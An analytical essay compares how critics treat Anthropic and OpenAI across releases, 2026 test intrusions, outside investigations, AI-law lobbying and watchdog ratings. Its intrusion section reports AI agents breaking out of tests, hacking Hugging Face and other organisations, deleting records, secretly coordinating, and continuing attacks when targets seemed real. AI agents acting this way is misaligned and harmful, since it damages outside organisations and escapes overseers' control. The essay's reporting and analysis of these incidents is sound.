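Several people who knew the company well got the same impression from its leaders and staff, so they probably didn't invent it. But nobody can show exactly what Anthropic committed to do, or for how long.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum looked at the practical harm instead. The author reasoned that if Claude 3 made OpenAI release its next model three months sooner, OpenAI could save some of that time by cutting safety testing. The author thought this unlikely, because Claude 3 was only slightly ahead. Commenters disagreed about whether it was ahead in any way that mattered, and one dismissed the benchmark scores as advertising. Another concluded that filling a company with effective altruists made very little difference to its decisions.

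Ten weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o after a single week of safety tests. The author had described this kind of cut to testing, but the launch date suggests that OpenAI had Google in mind at least as much as Anthropic.

OpenAI has had no closely comparable dispute. It pushed the frontier much further with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute responded with an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything stronger for six months. But OpenAI's 2018 charter had said that it needed to be at the cutting edge, so nobody could accuse it of breaking its word. People who were angrier about Claude 3 than about GPT-4 were reacting to what they saw as a betrayal, so their anger is little evidence of how dangerous they thought either model was.

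The argument about ambiguity applies to both companies. Anthropic's critic said a company shouldn't benefit from vague assurances, and OpenAI's critics said much the same about the vague wording in its framework. Someone who blames readers for misunderstanding Anthropic in 2024 should also have some sympathy for OpenAI's reading of its own framework in 2026. OpenAI's position is harder to defend, though, because its framework was in writing and the law required the company to follow it.

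### The test intrusions of summer 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that its models had broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also entered one other outside service and, in the following days, taken control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been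 exchanging messages.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

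| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another | Seven separate runs across four incidents |
| Known effects | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; four private repositories downloaded | Harmful software run on 15 outside systems; user data downloaded and records deleted in another incident |
| From intrusion to public disclosure | Eight days after the Hugging Face compromise ended | Over three months for some cases; about eight for the January one |
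| From the company's discovery to disclosure | Two days | Seven days for the first three incidents |
| Outside investigation | Three people, six days on site; published in August | METR, eight weeks with an option to extend; agreed in September |
| What it paused | Affected tests, then some training of its latest models | Cybersecurity tests, then higher-risk training exercises |

The times to disclosure depend heavily on which event they are measured from. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a day after its own alarm, and told the public on the 21st. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on the 16th, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a related test, and on-call staff advised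 that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these failures.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It contacted the affected organisations four days later and published its account on 30 July. The organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, which might have stayed hidden if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. Anthropic counted this in its own favour, with some justice. But it had itself failed to notice the break-ins by its own models for months, until a rival's scandal prompted it to look.

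Both companies slowed their own work. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic paused higher-risk training exercises on unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. OpenAI's pause appears to have disrupted its core work more, but OpenAI also had the bigger failure to fix.

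### Why the reactions can't simply be compared

OpenAI's models broke out of an environment the company had meant to seal. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a configuration mistake, and Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. OpenAI's agents cooperated on a large scale, while each of Anthropic's worked alone. Someone who worries about losing control of AI has good reason to find OpenAI's incident more frightening, and that reason doesn't depend on which company was involved.

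Anthropic made this case for itself in July. It said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It also noted that its newest model had stopped when it identified a target as real.

By September, Anthropic had largely withdrawn that account. It now thought its models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran the worst case with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's decision to stop, which had seemed encouraging, may have been luck, because the model usually carried on attacking when researchers reran it from points in its incident.

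This is a small, informal outcome test. Anyone who accepted Anthropic's innocent explanation in July gave it too much benefit of the doubt. Anthropic found the mistake itself and published it within six weeks, which is a reason to trust its corrections more than its first accounts. The episode can't show that people believe Anthropic more readily than OpenAI, because that would require knowing who believed each company's early explanation.

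The press didn't adopt Anthropic's gentler description. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) put the hacking in the headline and covered it alongside OpenAI's. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report from September, Daniel Kokotajlo suspected both companies of talking about danger to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to do something about it. By then OpenAI had more incidents to explain, because the research group Transluce had just revealed that OpenAI agents had also hacked American and Australian government websites.

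METR asked all AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Who controls the outside investigation

The terms of those investigations are easier to compare than the intrusions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating its incident on behalf of METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and June and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

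Commenters on LessWrong, where the investigators posted *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, were grateful for the report but angry about the limits on the investigation. One complained that the investigators could answer only seven set questions and had no access to the model behind most of the activity. The investigation reminded the same person of an earlier inquiry into Altman's conduct, which they considered more or less a cover-up. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice when they needed more data.

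OpenAI said it had also locked its own researchers out of the model. That could be a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, and one commenter guessed that OpenAI was also protecting research secrets. When this person supposed that OpenAI must have thought through the effect on future AIs, another replied that most of the people who would think about that had already quit. This reply relied largely on OpenAI's reputation. The departures of 2024 gave the second commenter a reason for suspicion, but the commenter had no direct evidence about this decision.

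The strongest objection came from a commenter who wrote that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR back. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said it had.

Anthropic has offered METR better terms for its own incidents. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and employees may share confidential information with it. Both were among the things the commenters wanted from OpenAI. But METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, so there is no equivalent report for people to judge.

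METR's other work on Anthropic is a closer test of the rule about editorial control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither. The review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and METR expected different terms in future.

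METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used its power in November to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative about the risks. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that might help other developers move faster, and people who fear an AI race may well approve of that. Mowshowitz called one of the redactions unfortunate and spent most of his discussion of the assessment on how alarming the findings were.

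He isn't the commenter who rejected the OpenAI report, and the two documents had different purposes, so this doesn't show anyone applying a double standard. But the commenter's rule had no exception for companies with good reasons. Anyone who accepts that rule has to be just as wary of METR's reassuring conclusion that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe.

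## Lobbying on AI laws

METR could examine Anthropic's models only on terms that Anthropic accepted, and a company can drop a voluntary safety framework whenever it wants. A law could set the terms of outside testing and make safety frameworks mandatory, so critics watch closely what each company asks of lawmakers. Much of this lobbying happens in private meetings, and outsiders mostly see letters, leaked drafts and donations.

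### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and take precautions against catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply. Opponents claimed it would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. The blog post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* began with suspicion of the bill but reported that Mowshowitz, after reading it closely, found it "a pretty good bill" that people were misrepresenting.

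OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, and argued that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic wrote in July to ask for amendments. In August, after lawmakers had changed the bill, Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic's July letter asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant punishing companies after a catastrophe instead of deciding beforehand what precautions they must take. This is a strange request from a company that thinks AI could kill everyone, because penalties can't be enforced after a catastrophe that no one survives. Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Re Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* asked for proof that Anthropic had written the letter and called this passage "particularly concerning".

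A critic later wrote on the same forum that Anthropic had lobbied hard to weaken the bill, had tried to kill it, and had behaved better than its rivals only because of pressure from inside the company. A defender called the first claim complicated and the other two false. The defender said that the strong bill couldn't have passed and that Anthropic had tried to weaken it enough to pass. Newsom vetoed the weaker version anyway, so it's unclear whether the concessions were worth making.

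The complaint against OpenAI was simpler. Former employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed an actual bill.

The companies acted differently, and the bill's supporters had good reason to be angrier with OpenAI. But a company that offers possible support can get a bill weakened more easily than one that opposes it, so critics who looked only at the final positions could have missed some of Anthropic's influence. Critics on LessWrong noticed it, but their objections reached far fewer people than OpenAI's opposition did.

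### Subpoenas and campaign money

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena (a legal demand for documents) from OpenAI. It asked for private messages, including some about SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks, which Encode was then helping to pass. Several other nonprofits, including Tyler Johnston's Midas Project, had also received subpoenas. OpenAI said it was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk and wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, said publicly that this didn't seem great.

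Anthropic doesn't appear to have done anything similar, so this episode has no matched pair. It is still useful for testing for a double standard, because it gave Calvin and Johnston strong personal reasons to prefer Anthropic. Even so, Johnston later signed the open letter against Anthropic, and Calvin became one of the angriest critics of its draft bill.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Besides setting rules on safety frameworks, the bill required large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quoted the company as still preferring federal rules but being unwilling to wait for Washington. In one respect, Anthropic gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill, since it wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many rivals already did.

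That spring, Congress had been considering a federal law that would preempt, or override, state regulation of AI. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members to vote against it, which angered White House officials at a time when most of the industry was courting them.

Anthropic didn't support every state bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, partly because he thought small companies might face huge fines for minor breaches. A forum commenter called that scaremongering, because courts normally keep the largest fines for severe violations. Anthropic had its best claim to be the pro-regulation company that year, but people in the community still checked what it said about particular bills.

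Money linked to both companies also went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported that it started with a combined total of more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and described its aim as discouraging AI regulation. Brockman gave as an individual.

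Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports regulation. The money was the company's own, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* When Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, an arm of Leading the Future spent millions against him, an affiliate of Public First Action supported him, and he lost.

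Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would rather neither group existed, but was glad to have some money on the side of regulation. This isn't a double standard if critics object to what the money is for. But if they object to AI companies buying influence over their own regulators, Anthropic is the more obvious offender, because the company itself gave the money.

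OpenAI's critics have rarely distinguished between the company and its president, Brockman. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, discussed the views of OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, alongside the spending of a super PAC that Brockman helps to fund. In April, Mowshowitz had already accused OpenAI's "lobbying arm" of doubling down on bad faith in *AI #165*.

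### The draft bill that leaked in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft federal law on AI safety. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, test their most powerful models and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department.

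The department couldn't then stop the model on its own and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use.

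The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* noted. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced that summer. The table is based on comparisons by Mowshowitz and by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank.

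| | Anthropic's draft compared with the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Emergency power to stop a model | Much weaker |
| Officials' power to write new safety rules | Almost none, where FRONTIER gives a lot |
| Overriding of state laws | Stronger |
| Transparency | Stronger |
| Outside evaluators | Continuing appointments and better access to information |

### What the critics objected to

Mowshowitz called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic was promoting the draft. He thought the company worried more that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government couldn't enforce rules against everyone. He admitted that he was at a conference and hadn't had time to read the bill, so he relied on people who had. His judgment was hasty, but he hardly gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt.

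Calvin had read it and said it made him "viscerally angry". He argued that two of its provisions were especially bad together. One seemed designed to stop states and their courts from suspending a dangerous model. The other set a very high bar for the federal government, the only authority left. Officials would have to show in detail why nothing short of blocking the model would work, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder than under existing law. Nate Soares made the same objection.

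States were already using the powers that Calvin wanted to protect. Eight were suing OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reported that they had asked for an order to stop further tests of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place. If Calvin read the draft correctly, Anthropic was proposing to weaken a power that states were trying to use against its main rival.

Bores compared the draft with Anthropic's policy framework from June, in which the company wrote that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless it passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He found the draft weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's own test it shouldn't have overridden any state laws. He also asked how anyone could see that summer's break-ins by AI agents and still think a proposal from June was enough. A group that Anthropic funds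 had supported him in an election four months earlier, but that doesn't seem to have softened his criticism.

Bullock was kinder at first. He thought Anthropic deserved some credit for a "pretty reasonable" bill, which was more than other leading companies had offered. He agreed that it was weaker than FRONTIER but thought this was defensible, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad emergency powers.

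The government had already used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models from 12 June until the end of the month, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements, thought the company admitted that its work was extremely dangerous but was even more frightened of an executive branch that could stop it at short notice.

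Calvin's anger prompted Bullock to add an objection. The draft didn't require the government to license evaluators, so evaluators might compete for business by offering the companies the easiest audits. He wrote that Anthropic might trust itself to choose a good evaluator, but asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do so.

People outside the safety community disliked the threshold too. Mother Jones objected that the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that helped with fraud. Its writer clearly had no special expectations of Anthropic but still found the threshold too high.

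### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that weekend, and Mowshowitz published the reply with his own comments. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its newest ideas weren't ready.

He said Anthropic had meant the preemption language to be narrow and would rewrite it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The draft already left states in charge of child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability. He added that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a safety law unless it limited regulation somewhere.

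He compared the proposed court order for blocking models to the orders used against urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He agreed that the bar shouldn't be so high that the power never got used. Mowshowitz answered that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger whose costs and benefits can be weighed, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

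Cimino defended the threshold by saying that it came straight from Californian law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them to define the catastrophes that companies must plan for and report on. It doesn't require a regulator to prove that one is imminent before acting. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the Hugging Face break-in fell short of the threshold, even though any reasonable person would agree that OpenAI should have had to report it. Cimino said the draft separately required reports when a model broke containment and got into outside systems, which would partly answer that complaint.

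Mowshowitz did give Anthropic credit for proposing to let a court halt a model's use inside the company, which he called a big improvement on earlier proposals. His larger objection was to the timing. Meta had just withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the elections, and he expected the House, and probably the Senate, to change hands. He couldn't see why a safety company would offer a compromise to opponents who were losing.

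Dario Amodei later replied publicly to Calvin, who had listed the draft among nine reasons to doubt the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He also pointed to lobbying that had put the company at some disadvantage, such as its support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and his June essay asking for the government to have the power to block models. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. He welcomed the scrutiny, writing that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get "harshly criticized basically every day".

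### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September, five weeks before the leak, OpenAI made its own appeal to Congress. Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and asked for binding national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company also backed four Californian bills and said it had changed its mind about some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal and noted that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills.

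OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and promised to keep supporting state laws until then. This suggests OpenAI may want federal rules to replace state ones, though it did not specify to what extent. It was also asking the outgoing Congress for a law, the same timing that annoyed Mowshowitz when Anthropic chose it.

OpenAI's appeal doesn't seem to have drawn clause-by-clause criticism like that of Anthropic's draft bill, and it had no clauses to criticise. A company can ask for "independent assessment" without deciding who chooses the assessor, or for national rules without saying which state laws they would override. Anthropic had to settle these questions to write a bill, and the leak made its answers public.

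Critics had more to object to from Anthropic in October, so their greater anger at it doesn't show that they had become stricter with it than with OpenAI. Stan complained that the money of OpenAI's president was being used against the states. That complaint was at least as serious as most of those about the draft, but it concerned a gap between words and spending rather than the terms of a proposed law.

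### Two essays on the same day

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI down, and Altman and Brockman published one a few hours later. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported on both. Altman and Brockman argued for limiting how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond human control.

Amodei was more specific, calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators working inside the companies, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before proceeding. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. This was meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human involvement. He now wrote that a federal law should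 be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, whereas Anthropic's draft six weeks earlier had leaned towards a ceiling.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and about keeping companies liable for harm. He doubted that the risk assessments would constrain companies, because a company could write one version for the regulator and keep another for itself, as he thought Anthropic had already done under SB 53. His opinion of Anthropic's proposals improved where the proposals did, as one would expect if he was judging them on their content.

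Bullock's opinion had moved far in the other direction. He called the essay "very good" in a post quoted by Common Dreams, but wrote that people had to judge Anthropic by its actions. He said the only federal safety bill it had promoted did none of the sensible things in the essay. He now described the October draft as a bill to let nobody constrain the company, and didn't believe Anthropic had written it by mistake. He added that everything about its past lobbying was consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible.

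That last claim is too strong. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied to preserve the states' power to regulate AI, and annoyed the White House by doing so. The draft also hadn't changed since October, when Bullock found it "pretty reasonable". Calvin's reading may have persuaded him, or he may have been reacting to the contrast with Amodei's essay. He said he would think of Anthropic as a basically good actor again if it publicly backed a strong bill based on the essay, but he predicted that it would go on opposing strong laws. Outsiders can check that prediction, since Anthropic will have to take a position on real bills.

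Others thought Amodei's proposals were too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the waiting periods were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project feared that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Altman and Brockman's essay seems to have attracted less detailed criticism, perhaps because it was less specific.

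### Whether October was the end of leniency

The reaction to the draft counts against the claim that the safety community covers for Anthropic. Some of the community's best-known writers condemned the company within a couple of days, before it had explained itself. Calvin and Bores criticized it without holding back, though both had reasons to be grateful that Anthropic wasn't OpenAI.

Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to "say it isn't so", and Bullock spoke of viewing it as a good actor "again", so both had evidently trusted it more before. A fair critic would also lose trust after bad news, so anyone arguing that they had been too lenient until then would need to point to a comparable act that they had excused.

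Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 is the closest candidate. Its proposals would also have made it harder for a government to step in before a disaster, but the letter caused much less anger. By 2026, however, models had broken into real companies, there were state laws that could be lost, and Anthropic was worth far more. Anthropic had also ended up cautiously supporting the bill in 2024.

Bullock provides a better comparison because he had also reviewed a proposal that didn't come from an AI company. In July 2026, in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. His first comments on Anthropic's draft in October, as quoted by Mowshowitz, were mostly about rulemaking and emergency powers, and he didn't say the draft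 would do more harm than good. By his July standard, he may have been slightly gentle with Anthropic. This is only a hint, because the two proposals could have differed in how much state law they overrode.

Whether Anthropic faced a higher standard depends on the objection. Calvin's point about court orders would have been just as valid if OpenAI had written the draft. Bores held Anthropic to something it had published in June, which is fair as long as he would do the same to OpenAI. About two weeks before the leak, Mowshowitz had warned in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* that somebody would try to block state laws in the session after the election, so he hadn't invented that objection for Anthropic.

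But he also wrote that a company "purportedly existing to promote safety" had no need to propose such a bill, which he would have expected from opponents of regulation. He did expect more of Anthropic here, but he would presumably have fought the same bill from OpenAI too, with less surprise. The higher expectation probably made people angrier and more disappointed, but it doesn't seem to have determined whether they thought the bill was bad.

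### Do OpenAI's leaders escape hard questions?

Someone from OpenAI once defended the company on LessWrong by saying that it got plenty of critical press and that its leaders took part in public events, podcasts and question-and-answer sessions. Another user asked for one example of those leaders facing a series of questions that seriously tested whether their reasons for opposing regulation made sense from a safety perspective, but nobody appears to have given one in the thread.

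Senators questioned Altman about regulation in 2023 and 2025, so he hasn't avoided the subject entirely. The user was asking for a more demanding interview, by someone who knows the safety arguments and keeps asking questions after the first answer. OpenAI's reversal in September was a good opportunity for one. The company said a jump in capabilities had led it to support bills it had previously declined to endorse, and an interviewer could have asked which of its earlier objections had turned out to be wrong.

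Anthropic's people have had more of this kind of questioning. Cimino went through four criticisms of the draft, and Mowshowitz argued with each answer. Calvin put nine accusations to Amodei and got a reply to all of them. This is partly because Anthropic's staff answer critics, who will probably spend more time on a company that replies than on one that sends out a blog post. Anthropic may therefore get tougher questions because it is easier to talk to. OpenAI gets plenty of hostile coverage, but an article about Brockman's donations doesn't require anybody at OpenAI to defend an argument.

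Even so, Amodei has not said whether he would support a pause that included authoritarian states. He opposes a pause partly because those states might get ahead, and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether including them would change his position.

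## Whether Anthropic's record is better

Many of the milder judgements of Anthropic rest on a belief that it generally behaves better than OpenAI. Mowshowitz expected more of its leaders, and Bullock once considered it a basically good actor. If they were right, a fair critic can give Anthropic more benefit of the doubt about its motives, depending on how much better its record is.

Suppose a critic judges from their records that the chance of bad faith is 40% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI. Both companies then do the same thing, which is three times as likely from a company acting in bad faith as from one acting in good faith. By Bayes' rule, she should be 67% sure of bad faith at Anthropic and 75% sure at OpenAI, so she should sound nearly as suspicious of Anthropic as of OpenAI. Their records would have to differ much more than this to justify calling one company innocent and the other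 guilty after the same act.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its report card, the *AI Safety Index*, about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers, mostly professors, gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

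| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) |

The report gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in one sentence of its text. The C looks right, since OpenAI scored just under 2.3, the value of a C+. Anthropic scored 2.66, just under the 2.7 that a B- is worth. The companies are 0.38 points apart, or about one step on the scale, such as from a C+ to a B-.

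Google DeepMind came third with 2.01 and Meta fourth with 1.32. If critics treated the companies in line with these scores, they would be a little gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI, a little gentler with OpenAI than with Google DeepMind, and much harsher with Meta.

Anthropic came first in the two previous editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July and December 2025.

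| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 0.54 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 0.36 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 0.38 |

OpenAI closed about a third of the gap in late 2025 and has stayed there since. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers each time, so a movement of a few hundredths isn't meaningful.

The uncertainty in even the 0.38 gap is hard to estimate because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. If each reviewer's gap between the two companies typically differed from the average by 0.7 points, the average across seven reviewers would have a standard error of about 0.26, and 0.38 could easily be luck. Anthropic has placed first three times in a row, which makes luck less likely, though several reviewers sat on all three panels.

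The gap also comes mostly from a few domains. By letter grade, Anthropic led by a full grade in governance, 0.7 of a grade in current harms and 0.6 in information sharing. The current harms domain covers safety benchmarks, users' privacy, and incidents such as the lawsuit that blames ChatGPT for a teenager's death. These matter, but they aren't the main reason the safety community worries about AI.

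Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to that worry. The institute says Anthropic led five domains, so it must have been slightly ahead in this one before rounding. Several reviewers described both companies as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control. One called Anthropic's plan for preventing this "sensible but entirely inadequate". OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tested for a broader range of dangers and used more varied outside testers. Someone who cares only about extinction would find little reason in these grades to treat the two companies differently.

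Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from a C in July 2025 to a C+ in December and a B- in July 2026, even though the July 2026 edition was the first since the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the report's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. But the domain's four indicators cover how well a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for doing so, not whether it kept its earlier promises. Version 3.0 of the framework was detailed, so it could score well while promising less.

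That may be leniency, but an impartial reviewer could have reached the same grade by following the indicators. Either way, the B- is a poor rebuttal to the claim that Anthropic broke its word.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Two other watchdogs have rated both companies. SaferAI, which lowered Anthropic's rating in 2024, updated its ratings in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch on 15 September 2025, so his scores predate the end of Anthropic's promise to pause and the break-ins of summer 2026.

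Neither SaferAI nor AI Lab Watch is a fully separate check on the index. In July 2025 SaferAI analyzed the institute's framework domain, where both companies got a C. For the 2026 edition the institute's reviewers did the scoring, but they used SaferAI's indicators, and the institute drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. If all three put Anthropic first, that would be fewer than three independent opinions.

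### Counting safety research

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke counted publications to try to avoid relying on expert opinion. He wanted to see whether the companies' published research matched a ranking that he says the safety community generally believes, with Anthropic first and Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied for second.

Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. He used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the share of safety work changed over time.

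Anthropic's share fell steadily and OpenAI's rose. Finke concluded that OpenAI was "comparatively much better than it is credited for" and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023. He thought someone judging the two only by their current output might rank them equal.

The samples are too small to support much of this. Finke calculated 90% confidence intervals, which give the range of true shares that fit the data reasonably well, and noted that the companies' intervals overlapped or nearly did. The intervals are wide because Anthropic averages only about 17 posts a year and OpenAI about six. If half of each company's posts in a year were about safety, a simple 90% interval would run from about 30% to 70% for Anthropic and from about 16% to 84% for OpenAI. Finke's curves also use data from neighbouring years, so their intervals should be somewhat narrower.

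Because the intervals overlap, these data can't firmly establish either the community's ranking or its reverse. The overlap doesn't prove that the companies are equal, since intervals can overlap a little even when a difference is real.

The count also missed part of Anthropic's work. When Finke posted the study on LessWrong as *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the program hadn't searched. The commenter gave 15 examples from a list that Claude had compiled. Finke agreed that he would have to make a second version. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to that site over the years, the omission could have produced much of the downward trend.

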